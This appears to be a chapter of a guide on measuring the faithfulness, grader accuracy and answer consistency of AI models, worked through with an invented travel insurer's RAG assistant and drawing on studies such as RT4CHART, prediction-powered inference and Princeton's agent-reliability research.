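2. A grader compares each claim with short, overlapping sections of the context, by default 25 sentences long. If any section contradicts the claim, the program provisionally labels it contradicted. If none does and at least one section supports it, the label is supported. Otherwise the label is "not in context".
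3. The grader checks each claim again with the whole context in view, and can change the label.
4. If any claim is contradicted or missing from the context, the program flags the answer.

In the example, the context contradicts the first two claims and does not mention email support. The program reads the context twice to handle claims like the one about the extension, whose supporting sentences are too far apart to fit into one of the example's short sections. Its provisional label is therefore "not in context", which the grader corrects when it processes everything together. Two of the five claims have support, so faithfulness is 0.40 by the RAGAS formula. If only contradictions lowered the score, it would be 0.60.

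The table compares RT4CHART with other methods on the 408 answers that reviewers re-annotated. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the number of answers each method would flag for every 100 that the reviewers faulted.

| Method | Flags that were right | Faulty answers found | Flags per 100 faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's HHEM | 100.0% | 26.9% | 27 |
| LettuceDetect, which marks spans | 92.1% | 23.3% | 25 |
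| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 86.1% | 63.0% | 73 |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% | 85 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 80.8% | 98.3% | 122 |

HHEM flagged no faithful answers but missed nearly three-quarters of the unfaithful ones. A company that used it to measure the rate of unfaithful answers on this set would have reported about a quarter of the rate the reviewers found. With RT4CHART and GLM-4.7, the company would have reported a rate about a fifth too high. Companies can correct a rate for such errors if they know how often the grader makes them.

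HHEM did better on the full set of 2,675 answers, finding 60.8% of the faulty ones, and 89.4% of its flags were correct. RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini found 92.0%, but more than a fifth of its flags were wrong. The labels for this set may favor RT4CHART somewhat. Yu and colleagues used a language model to pick out the answers whose original labels looked doubtful and reviewed only those, so errors that language models tend to miss are more likely to have stayed unmarked.

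Yu and colleagues emphasize that RT4CHART scored 83% higher than HHEM, the best existing detector, on the smaller set, by the harmonic mean of the table's first two percentages. Much of that gain comes from using a language model as the grader. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini scored 0.727 on this measure, compared with 0.776 for the full program and 0.424 for HHEM. The program's extra steps helped much more with locating the errors, where it scored 0.404 for marking the right words and the single prompt scored 0.081. If the insurer only wants to know how many answers are unfaithful, a single prompt may be nearly good enough, but to repair them it needs to know which claims are unfaithful. RT4CHART costs about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini.

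The program is weaker at telling contradictions from missing support. It labeled only 41% of the answers that contradicted their source as contradictions, though it could still flag the others as unsupported. This is another argument against a faithfulness score that counts only contradictions, since that score is meaningful only if the grader makes this distinction correctly.

Yu and colleagues describe two recurring kinds of error. In one, RT4CHART can miss a change in certainty when the answer is otherwise close to the source. If the insurer "may" refund a cancelled hotel booking under its policy, but the assistant's answer is that it will, RT4CHART may accept the claim, and a customer may cancel a booking because of it.

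The program can also flag faithful answers when the context contains repeated or conflicting statements. Suppose the search retrieves last year's policy booklet, which gives customers 48 hours to report a theft to the police, and this year's, which gives them 24. Whichever deadline the assistant gives, one of the booklets contradicts it, so the program provisionally labels the answer "contradicted". The grader can change that label when it reads the whole context, but the two passages may not show which booklet is current.

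## Testing the grader and correcting the rate

An automatic grader can miss wrong answers and flag correct ones. Unless these mistakes cancel out, the share of answers it flags differs from the share that are wrong. The invented travel insurer can measure how often its grader makes each mistake by having people label some of the assistant's answers and comparing their labels with the grader's. The same method works for faithfulness, with "unfaithful" in place of "wrong".

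### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a claims handler labels 500 randomly chosen answers, and the grader checks the same 500.

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by the grader** | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| **Passed by the grader** | 4 | 456 | 460 |
| **Total** | 20 | 480 | 500 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, here 16 ÷ 20, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes, here 456 ÷ 480, or 0.95. (Some papers treat a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps the two terms.)

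The insurer needs both figures because overall agreement can be misleading. This grader agrees with the claims handler on 472 of the 500 answers (94%), but a grader that passed every answer would agree on 480 (96%).

### Correcting the flagged rate

The flagged answers consist of the wrong answers that the grader catches and the sound ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

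Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose the insurer's grader checks another 10,000 answers and flags 8% of them. The true rate is then (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 4%. The grader flags 320 of the 400 wrong answers and 480 of the 9,600 sound ones, so 60% of its 800 flags are false alarms.

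The problem gets worse as the assistant improves, because the grader has fewer errors to catch and more sound answers to flag by mistake. The table shows what the same grader would report at different true rates.

| True rate | Flagged rate | False alarms, share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 4% | 8% | 60% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 0% | 5% | 100% |

At a true rate of 20%, the grader's missed errors and false alarms cancel out. Cutting the true rate from 4% to 1% would remove three-quarters of the insurer's errors but lower the flagged rate by little more than a quarter. Even if every answer were right, the grader would still flag 5% of them on average.

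The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the same 8% flagged rate would mean a true rate of 1.4%, and if it were 0.97, the true rate would be 6.5%. Sensitivity matters much less here, because there are few wrong answers to miss. A sensitivity of 0.70 would give a true rate of 4.6%, and 0.90 would give 3.5%.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that includes all three sources of uncertainty. Write *f* for the flagged rate among *n* answers, *t* for the corrected rate, *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity, and *w* and *s* for the numbers of wrong and sound answers in the labelled sample. The variance is approximately

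[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *t*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*w* + (1 − *t*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*s*] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

If the insurer knew the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly, its 95% confidence interval would run from 3.3% to 4.7%. With estimates based on 20 wrong and 480 sound answers, the interval widens to 1.2% to 6.8%.

The claims handler's 500 labels alone also give a rate of 4%, with an interval of 2.3% to 5.7%. Grading 10,000 more answers and applying the correction therefore gave a less precise result than using only those labels. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the correction does better than human labels alone. For this grader, the true rate would have to be between about 13% and 67%, however many answers it graded. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on another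 benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two sets of answers differently. It starts with the flagged rate among the many answers and adjusts it by the average difference between human and grader labels in the small sample:

estimate = flagged rate among the many + (human rate in the sample − flagged rate in the sample).

For the insurer, this is 8% + (4% − 8%), or 4%. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and gives the grader only as much weight as it deserves:

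estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (flagged rate among the many − flagged rate in the sample).

Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the grader's labels follow the human ones, and for the insurer it is about 0.37. If the grader had flagged 10% of the 10,000 answers but only 8% of the sample, the sample would probably contain a smaller share of errors than the 10,000 answers, and PPI++ would raise the estimate from 4% to about 4.7%.

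In the original example, all the methods give 4%, but their precision differs.

| Method | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 1.2% to 6.8% |
| PPI | 1.9% to 6.1% |
| 500 human labels alone | 2.3% to 5.7% |
| PPI++ | 2.5% to 5.5% |

Here, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from about 690 human labels alone, so the grader saves the claims handler about 190 labels. This saving is modest for 10,000 automatic grades, and a better grader would save more.

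In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI is always more precise than the correction unless the grader is perfect. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The correction's 90% intervals were between 76 and 96 percentage points wide, and those of PPI++ were between 27 and 30. The graders were weak. Their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing.

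The proof assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of all the answers. Suppose the insurer reuses 500 labels from last year, when 20% of the assistant's answers were wrong. A grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would have flagged 20% of that sample. The human and flagged rates therefore match, so PPI leaves this year's flagged rate of 8% unchanged. The correction still gives 4%, because it takes only sensitivity and specificity from the old sample. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

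The correction fails if sensitivity or specificity has changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology exam questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Fiedler shows that using one model's sensitivity and specificity estimates for both models can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which is better. To compare two versions of its assistant, the insurer should label a random sample of answers from each.

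### How accurate graders are

A grader's published accuracy depends heavily on which answers it was tested on. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 660 summaries by ten language models, choosing articles whose summaries popular automatic graders had disagreed about. Human annotators then marked the hallucinations. Of the 12 graders tested, GPT-4 Turbo did best, with a balanced accuracy of 58%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%. At 58%, the correction divides by only about 0.15, which makes any error in the flagged rate more than six times as large.

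FaithJudge, the grader that learns from marked examples, did much better on these summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports a balanced accuracy of 84%, with a sensitivity of 81% (322 of 396) and a specificity of 87% (176 of 203), excluding borderline summaries. If FaithJudge had the same specificity on a product with 4% unfaithful answers, it would still flag 16% of all answers. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary answers, but the insurer cannot know how many fewer without labelling some of its own product's answers.

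The paper also shows how much a grader's accuracy varies with the text. With the same instructions, o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 83% on summaries from RAGTruth and 63% on those from FaithBench.

Long source texts can also make graders less accurate. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested graders by their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and sensitivity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.71 on contexts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those over 5,000. On RAGTruth questions, it found 86% of the hallucinations, but only 48% of its flags matched the human labels. Some of the other flags may have been right, since RAGTruth's original annotators missed many hallucinations.

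The same study shows why the labels should come from people. A version of this grader had an F1 of 0.93 against labels produced by a language model, but 0.69 against human labels.

A grader can reach an F1 of 0.93 against human labels on an easier task. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for a biography of himself and marked the false statements, which he could do with certainty. He then tested five models as graders. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F1 of 0.93, with a precision of 99% and a sensitivity of 88%, while the other four ranged from 0.29 to 0.81.

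Monperrus gave the graders a list of every false claim he had found, such as a wrong birth year or an invented award. A grader only had to find matching statements in the biography and could not detect a new falsehood. The insurer could use such a grader to check whether known errors recur after an update, but the 0.93 does not show how well it would catch unlisted errors.

F1 is also unsuitable for correcting a rate, because it depends on the share of answers that are wrong. The insurer's grader has an F1 of 0.53 when 4% of the answers are wrong and 0.80 when 20% are, though its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases.

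### The grading prompt

Changing the instructions can make a good grader unreliable. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions as true or false. The researchers then gave language models two grading prompts. In one, they asked whether the short reference answer supported everything in the response, as in a faithfulness check. In the other, they told the grader to accept additional information unless it was false or contradicted the reference.

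The human graders judged 51% of Mistral 7B's 300 answers to be wrong. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 99%, including 144 of the 147 answers that were right. Switching to the other prompt raised its specificity from 2% to 73% and lowered its sensitivity from 100% to 89%. The choice of prompt affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less. With both prompts, the share of answers it flagged was within seven percentage points of the human rate for every set of answers.

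Valjakka and colleagues checked that the criterion, rather than the second prompt's longer wording, caused the difference. Lengthening the faithfulness prompt did not help, and shortening the factual one did no harm. The insurer should therefore repeat its test on labelled answers whenever it changes the grader's model or instructions.

### Preference for the grader's own family

Graders also tend to favor answers from their own model or related models. This tendency is hard to measure, since a good model may rank its own answers first simply because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing how different graders ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions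 higher than the other seven did. All eight models showed the preference, and it persisted with and without a list of grading criteria. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced it.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four families of open-weight models. Each grader chose the better of two answers and never judged its own. Support for a family's answers was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the grader came from the same family. Familiarity may partly explain this, since graders could predict text from their own family more easily, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The order of the answers was a larger problem, as graders reversed their choice in 55% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the two answers.

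The preference may not be universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude graders but not in Llama or Mistral graders. All these studies measured rankings, preferences or scores, so they do not show how much a grader's sensitivity or specificity changes when it checks a related model's answers against a reference.

If the insurer is choosing between models from two companies, it can use a grader from a third. It can also use a panel of graders, as the CustomGPT.ai researchers did, though the members' preferences cancel out only if the panel is balanced. A panel can be less accurate than its best member. With FaithJudge's method, a majority vote of four models had a balanced accuracy of 80%, compared with 84% for o3-mini alone.

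### When people disagree

So far the claims handler's labels have counted as the truth. Suppose a second claims handler labels the same 500 answers and also finds 20 wrong ones, but only 12 answers are on both lists. The two agree on 484 answers, or 96.8%. This sounds reassuring, but most answers are sound, so two people who each marked 4% at random would agree on 92.3%. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

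κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is 0.58 for the two claims handlers. The assistant's error rate is 2.4% if an answer counts as wrong only when both handlers mark it wrong, and 5.6% if one handler's mark is enough. That range is slightly wider than the PPI++ interval, which reflects only sampling error.

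Valjakka and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 for their short answers. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers choosing the better of two answers reached only 0.48. Annotators can agree and still be wrong on difficult RAG answers. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that after two rounds of training, their annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed.

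Some disagreements are slips. If all 16 disputed answers are sound and both claims handlers are equally careless, each handler wrongly marks about 1.6% of the answers as errors. A perfect assistant would then appear to have an error rate of about 1.6% when judged by one handler, so the insurer cannot meaningfully report a lower rate from one person's labels. If the insurer counts only the answers that both handlers mark, independent slips would produce a rate of about 0.03%.

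Extra labellers help less when people disagree about what counts as an error. If the assistant tells a customer to report a theft "as soon as possible", one claims handler may pass the answer because it is true, and another may mark it wrong because it omits the 24-hour deadline. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) notes that guidelines for grading faithfulness often do not specify how far annotators may rely on common sense or outside knowledge.

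Bao and colleagues gave such cases their own labels. "Benign" hallucinations are missing from the source but acceptable to a reader, for example because they are common knowledge, and "questionable" ones are open to dispute. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 39% without either group, 52% with the questionable cases and 66% with both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 49% to 84%, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. After the annotators had discussed their disagreements, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.75 for the clear cases and 0.58 when questionable cases had a separate category. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

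FaithBench deliberately uses difficult summaries, so borderline cases should be rarer in ordinary use. But even a few can change a very low rate. Reclassifying seven borderline summaries as faulty would have doubled the 0.7% rate on Vectara's old leaderboard.

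## Asking the same question again in different words

So far the invented travel insurer has put each question to its assistant in one wording, and usually only once. Its customers will ask about a stolen suitcase in hundreds of wordings, and two customers with the same problem should get the same answer. A variant is a rewording or small change to a question that should not change the correct answer. Consistency is the degree to which answers keep the same meaning when a question is repeated or replaced with a variant. Rabanser and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an airline's AI agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two. An airline that did this would risk damaging its reputation and possibly being sued.

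### Writing the variants

The insurer starts with its most common questions and those where a wrong answer would cost a customer the most. One is "How soon must I report stolen luggage to the police?", and the correct answer is within 24 hours. The table shows five variants of this question.

| Change | Variant |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "What's the deadline for telling the police that someone stole my suitcase?" |
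| Typing errors | "suitcse stolen how long to tel police" |
| Word order | "To the police, how soon must I report stolen luggage?" |
| Language | "¿En qué plazo debo denunciar a la policía el robo de mi equipaje?" |
| Irrelevant detail | "Someone stole the blue suitcase my sister gave me. How soon must I report it to the police?" |

The insurer can take variants from its logs or have a language model write them. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five variants of each test task. They defined four strengths of rewording, from swapping a few synonyms to imitating real users' typing errors, abbreviations and fragments, and used the last for their main results. In one example, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a variant is "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

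Someone then has to check that each variant still has the same right answer. Changing "stolen" to "lost" can change the answer, because a customer whose airline has lost a suitcase needs a report from the airline, not the police. "When should I tell the police?" is closer to the original, but "as soon as possible" is a fair answer to it and doesn't give the deadline the original question asks for. If such a variant stays in the test, the assistant loses points for reading the question correctly. The automatic filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes formatting artifacts and variants shorter than ten characters, so it would not catch a change of meaning. It is best to check the variants before anyone sees the assistant's answers, because afterwards it is tempting to throw out the ones it got wrong.

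### Running the test and grouping the answers

The insurer runs each variant several times, each time in a new session, because in a continued conversation the model's input would include its earlier answer, which it might repeat. Some products also keep a cache of earlier replies and reuse them when the same question comes in again. The insurer should switch the cache off for this test so that every run generates a new reply.

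All the runs should use the same version of the model, instructions and documents. Mixing the order of the variants also helps. If the insurer ran all the Spanish questions last, and its provider changed something just before them, any resulting difference in the answers would look like an effect of language.

Many models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. Setting it to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever a model allowed it, and results still varied between runs. They attribute the variation to technical causes such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how many other requests a provider's servers are handling. The insurer should test at the setting its customers get.

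A grader then groups the answers by meaning. "Within 24 hours" and "by this time tomorrow" belong together, although they share no words. Grouping is harder when answers overlap. "As soon as possible, and within 24 hours at most" could go with either "within 24 hours" or "as soon as possible", but those two do not belong together, because only one contains a deadline. The insurer can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand to group the answers by a single point, here the deadline. If it also cares whether the answers agree about uploading the police report, it can group them again on that point.

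### Twenty answers to one question

Suppose the insurer runs each of the five variants four times and gets these 20 answers.

| Variant | "24 hours" | "48 hours" | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Typing errors | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Word order | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Irrelevant detail | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **4** | **2** |

The simplest consistency score is the majority share, the size of the largest group divided by the number of answers. Here it is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%.

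Another score is the share of pairs of answers that agree. A group of *n* answers contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so the three groups contain 91, 6 and 1 agreeing pairs. The 20 answers form 190 pairs in total, of which 98, or 52%, agree. That is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the test have the same meaning. Unlike the majority share, pair agreement depends on how the minority answers are divided. If all six minority answers had been "48 hours", the majority share would still be 70%, but pair agreement would be 56%. Pair agreement is a simple case of a U-statistic, an average over all the pairs (or larger sets) in a sample. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose scoring AI agents with U-statistics in *Consistency as a Testable Property*.

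Neither score uses the correct answer. If the assistant had replied "48 hours" all 20 times, it would have scored 100% on both. A wrong answer that a product gives every time is a stable error, and repeating the question won't reveal it without a reference answer. The next section covers how far disagreement can help find individual errors.

Most of the inconsistency comes from the wording rather than from chance. Of the same 190 pairs, 30 compare two runs of the same variant, and 26 of those agree (87%). The other 160 compare runs of different variants, and only 72 agree (45%). If both rates had been about 50%, rewording would have added no variation beyond what the assistant shows on identical input. An insurer that ran each variant only once could not make this comparison.

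One question isn't enough to show that the assistant is worse in Spanish, because the fault could be specific to stolen luggage. The insurer needs to make the same five kinds of change to many questions before it compares the kinds.

### Changed passages or a changed answer

In a RAG product, the customer's wording usually goes to both the search and the model. Rewording a question can change which passages the search returns, or change the model's answer even when the passages are the same. Recording the passages for every run shows which happened.

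Suppose the records show that all four runs with typing errors retrieved the correct passage. The two abstentions then come from chance variation in the model's output, since its input was identical each time. In the Spanish runs, the search found last year's booklet because nobody has translated this year's.

To confirm the cause, the insurer can give the search one wording and the model another.

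| Wording given to the search | Wording given to the model | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 24 hours |
| English | Spanish | 24 hours |
| Spanish | English | 48 hours |
| Spanish | Spanish | 48 hours |

The answer depends only on the wording given to the search, so the insurer needs to replace the old Spanish booklet. A better model would not help. If the answer had depended on the wording given to the model, the insurer would have needed to change the model or its instructions.

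Some products have a language model rewrite the question before the search, so two runs of an identically worded question can retrieve different passages. The insurer should therefore record the rewritten question as well.

Comparing variants of one question also isolates the effect of wording better than comparing two question sets, because the same passage answers every variant. The students' questions and the generated ones for the Warsaw chatbot, for example, differed in topic as well as wording.

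### Questions whose answer should change

An assistant that replied "24 hours" to every question would be perfectly consistent. To catch a product that ignores its input, the insurer adds contrast questions, in which a small change should alter the answer. Its policy pays for essential items when luggage arrives more than 12 hours late, so the answer to "My suitcase arrived 14 hours late. Can I claim for a toothbrush?" should be yes, but no if the delay was 10 hours.

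These questions should be scored in pairs, with credit only when both answers are right. An assistant that always says yes gets half of the questions right but none of the pairs.

Contrast questions also help detect changes that raise the consistency score without making the assistant more reliable. For example, a developer could have the assistant reduce every question to a few keywords before answering. Every wording of the same question would become "suitcase, late, claim", but so would questions about a 10-hour delay and a 14-hour delay, which need different answers.

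### Scores for a whole test

A consistency score for each question is useful for finding faults. To describe the whole product, the insurer also needs scores that take account of whether the answers are right. One is the share of questions right on every run:

questions with every answer right ÷ all questions.

The stolen-luggage question fails, because six of its 20 answers were not right. The share of questions answered correctly on every run depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the assistant gives the right answer on 97% of all runs, with 20 runs for each of 100 questions. If it always fails on the same three questions, the score is 97%. If errors occur at random, the score is 0.97^20, or about 54%. The score also tends to fall as the number of runs rises, so a vendor who reports it should give the number of runs and variants.

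The other score compares variants with the original wording:

accuracy on variants ÷ accuracy on originals.

Suppose the insurer also asked the original question about stolen luggage four times and got "24 hours" each time. Accuracy would then be 100% on the original and 70% on the variants, a ratio of 0.70.

Over many questions, gains and losses can cancel out in this ratio. If the assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right in the original wording and 90 right in a new one, the ratio is 1.00. But eight questions may have gone from right to wrong and eight others from wrong to right, so that the wording decided whether the assistant got 16 of the 100 questions right. The insurer should therefore count the changes in each direction. A poor product can also have a ratio of 1.00, for example if it gets 20% of questions right in every wording.

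### The Princeton study of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, apply scores of this kind to AI agents, which take actions such as changing a booking as well as answering. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency, whether repeated runs give the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same;
- robustness, whether accuracy holds up when the wording, the data format or the tools' behavior changes;
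- predictability, whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds;
- safety, how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results.

The study covered 14 models in an early version and 15 in the version published in 2026. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which need web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each model attempted each task five times in its original wording. The researchers measured prompt robustness by dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals and capping the result at 1.

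The early version contained an error in the score for outcome consistency. The researchers recorded each run as a success or a failure. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, the score was meant to fall smoothly from 1, when all the runs had the same result, to 0, when half succeeded. The formula was

1 − *s*² ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)),

with negative values set to zero. Here *s*² is the sample variance, which for *K* runs with two possible results equals *K* ÷ (*K* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*). Whenever the results were mixed, the fraction was therefore *K* ÷ (*K* − 1), or 1.25 for five runs, and the score was zero. Averaged over all tasks, the formula simply gave the share of tasks with the same result every time.

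Four readers independently noticed the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that accompanies the study. The corrected score is (2*p* − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Early version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The use of the sample variance, which Princeton blames for the zero scores, is only part of the explanation. The sample variance is slightly larger than the variance of the five results themselves, but with the smaller variance, the fraction would have been exactly 1 for every task with both successes and failures, and the score would still have been zero. The correction works because it also replaces the denominator with 0.25, the variance when half of the runs succeed.

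The share of tasks with the same result every time is a good measure, and easier to explain to a buyer than the corrected score, (2*p* − 1)². The corrected score distinguishes an agent that fails one run in five from one that fails two, but it needs more runs than one might expect. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs instead of zero, because five results can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by chance.

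Both versions count failing a task every time as consistent. On Princeton's leaderboard, the least accurate of the 15 agents completes 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the others. Both versions also treat any two failures as the same result, even if one customer gets the wrong refund and another gets none. For the insurer's assistant, grouping answers by meaning is more informative.

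The most accurate agent on the leaderboard completes 80% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.85. With five runs per task, that score means the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for roughly 16% to 23% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same company, and suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task.

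Rewording was a bigger problem for the agents than broken tools. Twelve of the 15 scored at least 0.95 when the researchers simulated faults such as timeouts and server errors, but only two did so on paraphrases, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The researchers find this counterintuitive, but the way they simulated the faults may partly explain it. Their published pseudocode disrupts 20% of tool calls and then retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten remains after all three retries, so the agent would see a failure on about 2% of its calls, while the paraphrases affected every task.

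The effect of rewording also depended on the task. In the early version of the study, most leading models handled paraphrased airline requests well, but several did much worse on paraphrased GAIA questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service system allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while on the open web the same mistake can lead the agent to search for something else entirely. The insurer's assistant answers from a fixed set of documents, so its work is closer to the airline tasks.

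Their main conclusion is that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy has risen steadily. The latest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA those two were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models have since replaced them. The comparison also depends on the overall score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Several of its components were near their maximum even for weak agents, leaving little room to improve. Across the leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. A buyer learns more from the separate scores, especially those for outcomes and paraphrases.

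### Full Fact's daily questions

A test can also repeat its questions over weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives the first results of such a test. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand on five criteria, which were factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency. Full Fact defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and to different wordings of a question.

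The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive topics. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped answering coherently. A recurring weakness was that chatbots presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

An assistant may change its answer because the right answer has changed. Suppose the invented insurer asks its assistant about the police deadline every day for 70 days, and cuts the deadline from 48 hours to 24 on day 36. An assistant that answers "48 hours" until the change and "24 hours" afterwards is right every day, but only 49% of the pairs of answers agree. An assistant that alternated between the two answers daily would also score 49%. One that always answered "48 hours" would score 100% but be wrong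 for the last 35 days. The insurer therefore needs a reference answer for each date, and should compare only answers from periods when the right answer was the same.

Companies also update their chatbots, often without announcing it. If a wrong answer on Sunday becomes right on Monday, the cause may be chance, a new version of the model, or a web page that the search hadn't found before. A customer who relied on Sunday's answer is harmed equally in each case, but the remedy differs, and it would be unfair to call a product erratic because its maker had corrected an error. Asking each question only once a day cannot separate these causes. Asking it several times on the same day would show how much answers vary by chance, and a larger change between days would then point to an update or a new source. An insurer testing its own assistant can also compare the date of the change with its record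 of updates.

Full Fact also found that several chatbots gave a single answer as if it applied across the UK, even where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Contrast questions are designed to catch this weakness, and a tester could ask the same question once for each nation. A chatbot that gave four identical answers would look consistent, but at least one answer would be wrong.

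### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests repeated runs and variants together. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 544 simple questions, more than half of them about pictures. In one, the model has to look at a neon sign and give the color of the third letter of each word.

The questions form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has an original and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A new picture can have a different right answer, so a model cannot pass by repeating an earlier answer. To get credit for a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

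The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict rule, they passed 80.5% to 92.4% of the families, with an average of 85.8%. When one success in four attempts was enough, they solved every family. Kelly and colleagues conclude that these models can solve the tasks but do not do so every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

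The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and passed 92.4% of the families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70% (0.978^16), so they must be concentrated in a few families where the model fails repeatedly.

If each of the 136 families is counted once, the uncertainty interval for Astra's 92.4% runs from roughly 87% to 96%. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the published intervals also treat the family as the unit.

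The researchers chose questions in a way that makes models look less reliable than they would on everyday simple questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would seem absurd to a reader. The first condition favors questions that models answer correctly on some attempts but not others, so it probably lowers the scores and also widens the gap between scores on one try and on sixteen.

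At least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The leading models scored higher, so the exam does not show that people would pass more families of questions than the models would.

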